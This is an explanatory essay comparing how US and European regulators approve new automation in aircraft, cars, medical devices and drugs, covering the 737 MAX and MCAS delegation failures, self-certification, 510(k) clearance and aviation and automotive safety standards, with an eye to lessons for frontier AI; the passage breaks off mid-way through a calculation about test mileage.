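# Why aerospace, cars, medical devices and drugs approve new automation so differently, and what frontier AI could borrow

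## Approval before release in four industries

In several industries, a maker may not sell a new product, or change how it makes an old one, until somebody has accepted evidence that the result is safe enough. The United States applies this rule to aircraft, prescription drugs and many medical devices, but not to cars. An American car maker declares for itself that a model meets the federal standards, and then sells it. All four industries are automating their products and factories, and in all four, one mistake in a design or process can kill many people, but they differ widely in what they have to show before they may use the automation.

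The comparison interests people who work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because frontier developers also release one product to a great many users at once. In *Mission critical* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, conceded that AI has no perfect analogue but argued that the way safety is handled in medicines, transport and food could still inform AI rules. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched for precedents more systematically by scoring US federal agencies on five measures, including the number of restrictions in an agency's rules and its record of fining large companies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which handles drugs and devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both ranked in the top five per cent. The National Highway Traffic Safety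 Administration (NHTSA), which handles cars, is not among the sixteen agencies listed at that level.

That fits the usual impression of the three agencies, but the restrictions measure is crude and was offered only as a way to choose case studies. It counts words in the federal rulebook, and the FDA's top-scoring regulation is about food labels. The count also doesn't show whether restrictions apply before a product goes on sale or after somebody gets hurt, which is the main difference between cars and the other three industries.

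### The vocabulary of approval

A gate is a point at which a product, process or change is not allowed to go ahead until a named decision-maker has accepted stated evidence. A review is not a gate if nobody can refuse approval or if nobody decided beforehand what evidence would be enough.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that something matches its specification, from validation, which shows with evidence that a product or process does what its use requires. For a panel bolted to an aircraft fuselage, an inspector verifies the bolts by measuring the tightness of each one against the drawing, and an engineer validates the specified tightness by showing, through tests and calculations, that it will hold the panel on through years of pressurised flight. If the drawing specifies the wrong tightness, the panel can pass inspection and still come off.

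Some properties can't be checked on the units that will be sold. Testing whether a sealed vial is sterile, for example, means opening it, which makes it unsellable. Makers of such products rely on process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields good product. Qualification is the narrower part of validation that shows a particular machine or instrument is fit for its task before anyone relies on its output. A robot that tightens bolts needs qualifying, and so does the gauge that checks the robot. Change control is the set of rules that sorts later changes by risk and determines which of them need new evidence or new permission. A new bolt supplier, a new robot and a new version of the robot's software are all changes, but they seldom need the same scrutiny.

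On 5 January 2024, a plug filling an unused exit tore out of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon, with 177 people aboard. Eight of them suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents and has no part in approving designs, reported in its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* that four bolts required by the approved design to secure the plug were missing when Boeing delivered the airplane. Workers had opened the plug during manufacture without making the required removal record, and had closed it without the bolts. The board traced the accident to Boeing's poor training, guidance and oversight of the people doing such work. It also found that the FAA's surveillance had failed to make Boeing deal with a repeated problem.

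### Automation in the product and automation in the factory

Approving a design is therefore a different task from approving the way it is made, and both can involve automation. Autopilots, lane-keeping systems and programs that read medical scans are part of the product, while a welding robot or a camera that rejects cracked vials helps make it. In the drug industry, almost all the automation is in the factory, because a tablet contains no software.

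An autopilot flies among other aircraft and in bad weather, so whoever approves it has to consider how it will behave in situations that nobody can list completely. A welding robot does a known job behind a fence. Its errors reach the public only as bad welds, which the maker has several chances to catch before the product ships. Factory automation is therefore often easier to approve. Automated inspection is the exception because it replaces one of the chances to catch a defect, and if it fails unnoticed, the factory can keep shipping defective products with records that show they passed.

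### How similar are the risks?

The case for comparing the four industries at all rests on their having similar risks, and that is only partly true.

All four industries do make many copies of the same product, so a fault found in one copy may be present in others. On 4 November 2025 the left engine of a UPS MD-11 freighter, together with the pylon that holds it to the wing, came off during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. Within days the FAA grounded every MD-11 until its operator had inspected and corrected it, as Bloomberg reported in *FAA Says Cause of UPS Jet's Engine, Pylon Detachment Under Probe* (2025). Investigators did not yet know why the engine had come off, but the FAA judged that the unsafe condition was "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design", according to the order quoted in FreightWaves's *FAA grounds all MD-11 freighter aircraft for inspection*.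 In drug manufacturing, a contaminated tank contaminates every vial filled from it. Software is the clearest case because every copy of a version has exactly the same faults.

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 36,640 US road deaths for 2025, down from 39,254 in 2024. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, so the rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

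US airline deaths vary widely from year to year because a single crash can kill dozens of people. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics counted no deaths from crashes on large commercial airlines in 2023, according to Xia's *Flying still safest way to travel* (2025). In 2024, 321 people died in US civil aviation, none of them in an accident involving a scheduled airline, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The Louisville crash killed 14 more, by the NTSB's count of January 2026. The detailed tables in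 NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* stop at 2024, so the figure for 2025 has to come from adding up accidents. These two make 81 deaths, fewer than the roughly one hundred people who die on American roads each day.

Neither total measures what approval is supposed to control. NHTSA counts reckless and impaired driving among the leading causes of road deaths, and inspecting a car's design won't stop people from driving impaired. The NTSB blamed the Potomac collision on airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army, which had let helicopters fly directly beneath an active approach path. That was not a product failure in the ordinary sense. The NTSB also found that the jet's automated collision-avoidance system worked as designed, but that altitude limits built into such systems kept it from telling the pilots how to manoeuvre. The system would have passed verification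 because the fault lay in what its specification left out. A newer kind of system could have alerted the crew 59 seconds before impact.

Private flying is another reason not to judge an approval process by safety records. According to the National Safety Council, general aviation, which is mostly non-commercial flying, had 300 deaths on board and 0.721 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2024, while the rate for scheduled major airlines was zero. The FAA certifies most of those small aircraft too, though to lighter standards. Much of the difference must come from airlines' training, maintenance and flying practices.

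Exposure also determines how fast anyone can learn. Road deaths fell by only 2.5 per cent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, yet that meant 425 fewer deaths. Fatal airline accidents are too rare to provide so much data. Worldwide, there was one for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025. With nearly 40 million flights a year, a single accident moves the global figures, as the director general of the airlines' trade body, IATA (2026), pointed out. A regulator that relied on airline deaths to reveal a bad design would wait a long time and learn of it only after a disaster, which affects how much evidence it needs in advance.

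The number of deaths per event also matters, because it affects how easy a defect is to notice. An airliner crash can kill everyone aboard at once, so it is always noticed. A car crash seldom kills more than a few people, so a defect that kills a hundred will do so in dozens of separate crashes, spread over states and years, that someone has to connect. A dangerous drug can be even harder to detect, because the people who take it are often already ill and some of them would have died anyway.

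Illness changes the moral arithmetic as well. Keeping a new airliner out of service for another year costs money and convenience. Keeping back a drug that works costs lives, and so does approving one that does not work, if patients take it in place of something better. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's summary of what British regulators are for, the medicines agency answers for efficacy as well as safety and quality, whereas the aviation authority's aims are safety, security, the environment and fair treatment of consumers. Nobody asks an aircraft maker to prove that passengers are better off flying. (The contrast is not perfect, since healthy people take vaccines and contraceptives.)

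The last difference is the risk to bystanders. Pedestrians and cyclists accounted for 7,677 road deaths in 2025, or 21 per cent of the total, according to figures in TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). In the cargo plane crash at Louisville, 11 of the 14 people killed were on the ground, according to NTSB's *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff*. These people had not bought anything or agreed to the risk. Patients get a label and usually a doctor's advice, and most drugs and devices put only the patient at risk. If consent determined how strict approval is, cars would face stricter approval than drugs.

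### Four answers to the same question

They face a much looser one, as the US rules show in outline.

| Industry | Who decides before release | What evidence counts | How later changes work | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The FAA, which issues a type certificate (its approval of the design) and separately approves production. Delegated reviewers, often the maker's own employees, make many of the findings for it | Analysis, ground tests and flight tests against published airworthiness standards | Changes are minor or major; major ones need approval of their own | The NTSB investigates. The FAA can order repairs or ground the type |
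| Cars | The maker, by self-certification | The maker's own grounds for declaring that the car meets federal standards, which do not cover every new function | The maker decides, provided the car still meets the standards | NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, and the maker pays for the remedy |
| Medical devices | The FDA, except for most low-risk devices, which go on sale without its review | For most reviewed devices, substantial equivalence (being close enough to a device already on the market); for the riskiest, usually clinical data | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission, unless a plan that the FDA authorised earlier covers it | The maker reports deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Recalls follow, mostly at the maker's initiative |
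| Drugs | The FDA | Controlled clinical trials of safety and effectiveness, together with evidence about the manufacturing process | Major changes wait for approval, moderate ones need notice, minor ones go into an annual report | The maker reports side effects and recalls bad batches. The FDA can require new warnings or withdraw approval |

How dangerous a product is only partly explains how hard it is to get approved. Death counts alone can't show this, because they also reflect bad driving and bad airspace, but two other comparisons do. A car of much the same design can go on sale in America on its maker's word, but in Europe only after type approval, in which a government authority approves the vehicle type. The car is no more dangerous in Europe. The FDA asks for clinical trials before it approves a new drug, but lets many devices through because they resemble older ones, even though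 the patients and hospitals are the same. Danger does have some influence, since the riskiest devices face the heaviest demands. History, the feasibility of testing and the threat of lawsuits may each explain some of the rest.

### Two running cases

Two cases show how the systems handle the same problem. In the inspection case, a factory employs people to inspect each unit as it comes off the line and remove the bad ones. The maker replaces these inspectors with a camera and an image classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures to tell good units from bad. Some months later a supplier changes a material, which makes the units look slightly different, so engineers retrain the classifier on new pictures and put the new version on the line. The new version may miss some faults that the old one caught, even if it catches others for the first time.

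In the update case, the learned software is inside a product that customers already use, such as a driver-assistance system or a program that marks suspected tumours on scans. The maker trains a better version on data gathered since the sale and sends it to every unit in service. Any evidence examined before the product's release concerned the older version. This case applies to aircraft, cars and medical devices, but not to drugs, because a pill has no software to update. The inspection case can arise in all four industries.

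## Who decides: a regulator, a delegate or the maker

Before new software inspects parts or steers a car, somebody has to judge that it is good enough. That person may work for a government agency, the company that made the software, or a private firm that the company pays. In American aviation, responsibility for the decision can shift from one of these organizations to another while the work is under way.

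### Aircraft: three certificates and many delegates

Under Part 21 of the federal aviation rules, an airliner needs three approvals. The type certificate covers the design. After the maker applies, it and the FAA settle the certification basis, the list of standards the design must meet. The maker then writes certification plans, each proposing how to show that some part of the aircraft complies, through analysis, rig tests or flight tests. The maker must show that the design meets each standard, and the FAA makes a finding of compliance when it accepts the evidence. Once it has made a finding for every standard, the FAA issues the certificate.

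Published standards never cover every design, so the FAA writes special conditions for novel features. It can also grant exemptions or accept a different way of reaching an equivalent level of safety. Part of the standard for a new airliner therefore comes out of discussions between the agency and the applicant. In June 2026 the FAA proposed adding the exemptions and special conditions it issues most often to its rules for large aircraft, partly to save time and money (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*).

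The production certificate covers the maker's quality system, meaning the procedures that ensure each aircraft matches the approved design. A camera that replaces human inspectors on the production line falls under this certificate. Each aircraft also receives its own airworthiness certificate at the end of production, after a check that it matches the design and is safe to operate. New software for aircraft already in service needs approval as a design change.

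The FAA delegates most of this work. Congress allows it to assign findings to qualified people outside the agency, and it has done so for more than fifty years because its staff is limited and a maker's engineers know the product better. The main arrangement today is Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which the FAA created in 2005 and had fully in place by 2009. Under ODA, the FAA authorises a company to form a unit of its own employees. These reviewers examine their colleagues' evidence and make findings in the FAA's name, while the company continues to pay their salaries.

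The FAA meant to let manufacturers approve well-understood, low-risk designs and to keep the novel and safety-critical ones for itself. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data cited in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). That figure alone is weak evidence that the FAA delegated too much, since most of an airliner is well understood, but it is hard to decide which parts are not.

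### The 737 MAX

The House report is a very detailed public account of how delegation worked on one aircraft. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report is based on Boeing's own emails and presentations.

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus, the A320neo. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, so Boeing needed only an amended type certificate. Significant changes to an old design are supposed to meet current standards, but the FAA can make exceptions where that is impractical. It let Boeing leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which ranks simultaneous warnings for the pilots, after Boeing argued that installing one would cost too much.

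The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones and sat differently on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. FAA standards require smooth handling near a stall. Boeing first tried adding small metal vanes to the wings. When those did not do enough, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS read the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that angle grew too large, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

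MCAS originally worked only in certain high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when the angle of attack and g-force were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time. Test flights then showed poor handling at low speed as well. On 30 March 2016 the programme's general manager and its chief project engineer approved a redesign that also worked at low speed. The new version could move the stabiliser by about 2.5 degrees, because the tail has to move further at low speed to have the same effect. It no longer required a high g-force, so one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger it repeatedly. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. The chief project engineer later told congressional staff that when he approved the redesign he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

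About three hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per airplane if the FAA required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191. In June 2013 Boeing employees recorded a plan to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing function. Their reason was that if they stressed that MCAS was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". A delegated reviewer agreed with the plan.

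### What the FAA did not see

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. Delegating the safety assessment of the stabiliser system, which covered MCAS, mattered more than these totals. In April 2015 the FAA had rightly said that it would keep this assessment for itself. Boeing submitted a revised version in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted the submission and delegated its approval to Boeing's unit.

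The inspector general found that Boeing did not submit certification documents describing the changes to MCAS, including its much greater power to lower the nose (AIN, *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA*, 2020). The FAA's flight-test staff had learned of the changes, but its certification engineers had not, Courthouse News reported from the same findings. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities also found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups in pieces, so nobody at the agency had all of it.

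Some people at Boeing knew of possible problems with MCAS. In a 2012 simulator test, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. At least four delegated reviewers knew of the test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In December 2015, a delegated reviewer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had fought a test pilot's inputs, another engineer asked whether its repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague replied "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot might over time end up with the plane badly out of trim.

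On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The crew left that remedy out of their maintenance log entry. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, again after a false sensor reading had set off MCAS. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, 346 in all. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

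### Was delegation to blame?

Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS, because its employees had repeatedly described the system to regulators by name and had called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed the system's existence. It also conceded that some of the omissions it criticised broke no rule, because Boeing was not required to pass on the test result. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), found that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS even though the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process.

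Delegation affected what information reached the FAA. The international panel thought that FAA staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a separate paper on its unusual use of the stabiliser, and that such a paper would probably have exposed the danger. The people who could have explained MCAS to them worked for Boeing, which stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars if the FAA demanded simulator training. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of the delegated reviewers who responded had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Still, moving every decision back to the FAA would not have ensured strict ones. An FAA engineer working from the same incomplete papers might have approved the same design, and the agency's managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions.

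The FAA was also poorly placed to check on them. An earlier inspector general audit had found that the FAA's oversight of delegates often turned up paperwork errors instead of faults that could endanger an aircraft. In February 2017, a month before the MAX's approval, unions representing FAA staff warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find an unsafe design. The FAA's later review of the MAX, summarized in FAA (2022), listed seven safety issues, including the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of control MCAS had over the tail. The corrected software compares two sensors, acts only once for each high-angle event, and leaves the pilots able to overcome it with the control column.

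The FAA allowed the MAX back into service in November 2020, but Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

### The 2020 Act and the return of Boeing's authority

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Congress kept delegation but tried to fix it. If a system can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, the applicant must now tell the FAA how it works and how it can fail. That definition was plainly written with MCAS in mind. The FAA must approve each person a company picks as a delegated reviewer. Companies may not interfere with those reviewers, who may speak to the FAA directly. Before delegating a finding on a critical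 design feature, the FAA must check the maker's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish a reviewer through pay or layoffs. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its fourteen recommendations as open. One is for the FAA to update the rule on adding new technology to old designs, the situation that produced MCAS.

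Boeing has since regained much of the authority it lost. The FAA had stopped it from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787, a larger airliner, in 2022. In May 2025 the agency renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. On 29 September 2025 Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA restored Boeing's authority over all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, because eight months of data had shown comparable production quality whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates (FAA, 2026).

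Alternating weeks between the FAA and Boeing are a weak test of who decides better, though they allow a cleaner comparison than most industries get. Both sides knew whose week it was, the aircraft came off the same production lines, and the FAA was watching throughout. Boeing also had a strong incentive to behave well, because the trial would decide whether it got its powers back. The result applies only to the check on finished aircraft. As Airways pointed out, the decision does not put Boeing back in charge of certifying type designs, and the two MAX crashes were caused by a design.

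Under the earlier ban, the FAA, not Boeing, was issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates when Boeing delivered the 737-9 that later lost its door plug over Portland. The FAA certified the aircraft at the end of production without discovering that four bolts were missing behind a finished cabin wall.

In October 2026 the FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, the longest version of the aircraft, after years of delay. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), the approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. Congress had set these requirements in December 2022, when it exempted the remaining MAX models from a 2020 law that would have barred new certificates for airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. In return, the fleet had to get an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings.

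### Cars: the maker's signature, or an authority's

Under section 30115 of title 49 of the US Code, the maker of an American car certifies that the vehicle meets the federal safety standards and attaches a label saying so. It may not issue the certificate if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate was false. The standards describe the tests that NHTSA will apply, but a maker can rely on simulation or engineering analysis if it is willing to take responsibility for the result. NHTSA later buys some cars and tests them.

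The certificate covers only what the standards cover. They deal with such things as brakes, lights and crash protection, and no federal standard specifies how well driver-assistance software must steer. A maker that sends out a new version overnight therefore has nothing to certify about its driving, provided the car still meets the existing standards. A maker needs an exemption only if the car breaks one of them, for instance because it has no manual controls. (The same car does need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency for its exhaust emissions before sale, so self-certification is not some fixed American attitude to cars.)

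In the European Union, the maker takes the same vehicle to the approval authority of a member state. A technical service, usually a testing company designated by the authority, tests the vehicle or witnesses the maker's own tests. The authority also checks that the factory can keep building cars to the approved type, then issues a certificate valid throughout the Union. The maker then declares that each car it builds conforms to that type. Much of the technical content comes from UN rules, including the 2026 rules on automated driving. If a new technology does not fit the rules, the maker has to ask for an exemption and show that the technology is at least as safe. The lack of a suitable rule can therefore keep a new function off European roads, even though an American maker could sell it because no standard addresses it.

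An authority's approval is only as reliable as the evidence the authority sees. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed European type approval and American emissions certification with software that detected a test and reduced emissions while it ran. European makers can also choose which national authority to approach, and they pay the technical services. These are outside firms that want to keep their customers, so they have a conflict of interest like the one in Boeing's unit.

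Two bills before Congress in January 2026 would have extended the American approach to driverless cars. The draft SELF DRIVE Act required the maker to prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The maker would keep the document rather than submit it. Brooks (2026), who heads the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, called this "a quiz that the manufacturers write themselves, grade themselves". That is fair about the period before release, when nobody outside the company would have to read the safety case, but a little too harsh overall, since NHTSA could demand it in a crash investigation and the Secretary of Transportation could demand it formally. A companion bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, would have raised the limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 and automatically approved any application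 that NHTSA did not decide within a year.

### Medical devices: precedent as a route to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple devices, such as bandages, and most devices in this class need no review. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including most software that reads scans. Class III covers devices that support life or could cause serious harm, such as replacement heart valves.

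Most of the devices that the FDA reviews go through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the 1938 food and drug law as later amended. The maker names a device already on the market, called the predicate, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the differences must raise no new kinds of safety question, and data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the new device. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device.

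Such chains can become very long. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), writing in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, traced the ancestry of one metal-on-metal hip implant through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades. Its maker had withdrawn the implant because too many patients needed a second operation. Each step in the chain may have looked reasonable to the reviewer who allowed it. The 737 has a somewhat similar history, with each later model certified as a change to an earlier one.

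A maker with a new kind of device and no predicate can use the De Novo route if the risk is low or moderate. The FDA then judges the device on its own evidence and creates a new category for it, and later makers can cite the device as a predicate. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, for which the maker has to give reasonable assurance, usually with clinical data, that the device is safe and effective. The FDA makes the final decision on all these routes, though it lets accredited outside firms do the first review of some 510(k) submissions.

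In Europe, for all but the lowest-risk medical devices, the maker hires a notified body, which is an organisation, usually private, that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The body audits the maker's quality system, examines the technical file and issues a certificate. The maker then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Rules that took effect in 2021 require more clinical evidence and closer supervision of notified bodies, but the maker still chooses the body and pays it.

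### Drugs: permission even to experiment

Drug makers go to their regulator earlier than companies in the other three industries. Before testing an unapproved drug on people, a drug maker files an investigational new drug application with the FDA, which includes its animal data, manufacturing information and trial plan. The trial may start after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold. Car companies don't need federal permission to test new driving software on public roads, although some states require a permit.

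Trials usually go through three phases, from a few volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. The maker then submits a new drug application (or the equivalent for biological products such as vaccines). FDA staff often reanalyse the patient-level data, and inspectors may visit the factory. The FDA does not let the drug maker's employees make findings on its behalf. It either approves the drug or sends a letter listing what is missing.

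The FDA's main strength is this control over market entry, according to *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the technology industry. A company that cannot sell its drug has a strong reason to produce the evidence, and the FDA's influence drops once the drug is on sale. The study also points to a weakness in how the FDA is funded. Companies' fees pay for much of the reviewing, and the agency has to account to those companies for its budget. Unlike Boeing's delegates, the FDA's reviewers are independent of any one applicant, but the agency depends on the industry as a whole.

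### Do products do better under one decider than another?

Hwang and colleagues (2016), in the *BMJ*, came closest to a direct comparison. They tracked safety alerts and recalls up to early 2016 for 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that had received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010. Alerts or recalls affected 62 of the 232 devices approved first or only in Europe (27 per cent) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14 per cent). After adjustment for differences between the devices, the rate was 2.9 times as high for the European group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

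That gap is large, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of who decides. Makers chose where to apply first, and they may have taken their less proven devices to Europe because it required less evidence. The American group also had an advantage, because every device in it had passed the FDA and then obtained a CE mark. European notified bodies and the FDA applied different standards, so a notified body with stricter standards might have done as well as the FDA. Europe has since replaced the rules under which these devices came to market.

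Flannagan and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan and the Swedish research centre SAFER, compared crash data for vehicles built to American and European standards. The European vehicles carried a lower risk of serious injury in frontal and side crashes, and the American ones did better in rollovers. This mixed result is not what one would expect if government approval made cars much safer across the board. However, the study is better evidence about the effects of what the rules require than about the effects of who checks compliance, because the two sets of standards differ in content, and the roads and crashes differ too.

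Two 2023 studies in *JAMA* examined whether device recalls were linked to recalls of their predicates, the earlier devices cited as precedent for FDA clearance. Kadakia and colleagues studied 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44 per cent) had relied on a predicate with its own Class I recall. In a matched comparison, devices cleared using such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later. Everhart and colleagues examined more than 35,000 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018 and also found more recalls among those whose predicates had recalls still open when the maker applied.

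A copied flaw would produce this pattern, but some kinds of device, such as infusion pumps, are also hard to make reliable whatever precedent the maker cites, and that would produce it too. Matching can remove only part of this difference between kinds of device. Makers also start most recalls themselves, so a careful company may have more of them than a careless one. The FDA cleared every device in both studies, so the studies test its reliance on precedent and cannot show whether a different decision-maker would have done better.

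The same limit applies to a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* by Lee and colleagues, which covered 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them were recalled a total of 182 times, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general, and recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation. However, many of the devices were new, and a device that has been on sale for a year can only have had early recalls. Some of the products are also large scanners with an AI component, and a recall of the scanner need not involve the AI. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but had more than 90 per cent of the recalls. The reason may be pressure to launch quickly, as the researchers suspected, or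 that large companies have more units in use and more people looking for faults.

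## How much evidence is demanded before first use

Whoever decides also has to know how much evidence is enough. Makers and regulators of aircraft, cars and drugs all start from how badly a failure could hurt people, but they turn that into quite different demands. An aircraft maker argues that certain failures will almost never happen. A car maker also considers how often a dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could get out of it. A drug maker gives the product to volunteers and patients and counts what happens to them. (Most medical devices need much less, because their makers mainly have to show a resemblance to an older device.)

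### Aircraft: one in a billion

Engineers designing an airliner list the ways each system could fail and sort the failures into five classes by their effects. The FAA's guidance on system safety, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B (2024), describes these classes. The worse the effect, the less likely the failure must be. The class also determines how strictly the maker must develop any software that could cause the failure. Makers generally develop this software under DO-178C, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA accepts. Its objectives include reviewing the requirements and testing the finished code.

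| Failure class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Usual software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew close to being overwhelmed | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Possible injuries, or a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
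| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000, as a guide only | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

The target of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. About a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's systems, so regulators wanted all such failures together to cause no more than one serious accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has a hundred possible catastrophic failures, a number the FAA acknowledges was arbitrary, and gave each an equal share.

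Airliners must be designed so that no single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. This is one reason they carry two or three of many vital components.

All this depends on putting each failure in the right class. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct the problem. The rules allow a single broken part to cause a major failure but not a catastrophic one. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, a design that relied on a single sensor would have broken the rules.

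### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

The nearest equivalent for cars is ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, first published in 2011. American law does not require it, but most large carmakers follow it. Engineers give each hazard three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4, where E4 means a situation that takes up more than about a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm.

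The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, with D the strictest. If none of the ratings is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding them up. A total of ten gives level D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. A fault that locks the steering at motorway speed would score S3, E4 and C3, a total of ten, so it would be level D. If the same fault could occur only in conditions that make up less than 1 per cent of driving (E2), the total would be eight and the level would drop to B.

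Level D sets a target of fewer than ten random hardware failures per billion hours, ten times looser than aviation's figure for a catastrophic failure. For software, it calls for stricter design and testing methods rather than a failure rate.

The scheme fits automated driving badly in two ways. First, controllability no longer helps to distinguish hazards, because there is no driver to take over. Second, ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a driving program can fail to recognise a pedestrian while every part of it works as designed. A later standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers such shortcomings. It gives manufacturers a process for finding them, but manufacturers must justify how many are acceptable.

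### What a clean test record proves

It would be simpler to test the product until its safety was obvious. How much testing that takes is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a car has a probability p of causing a death in any one mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

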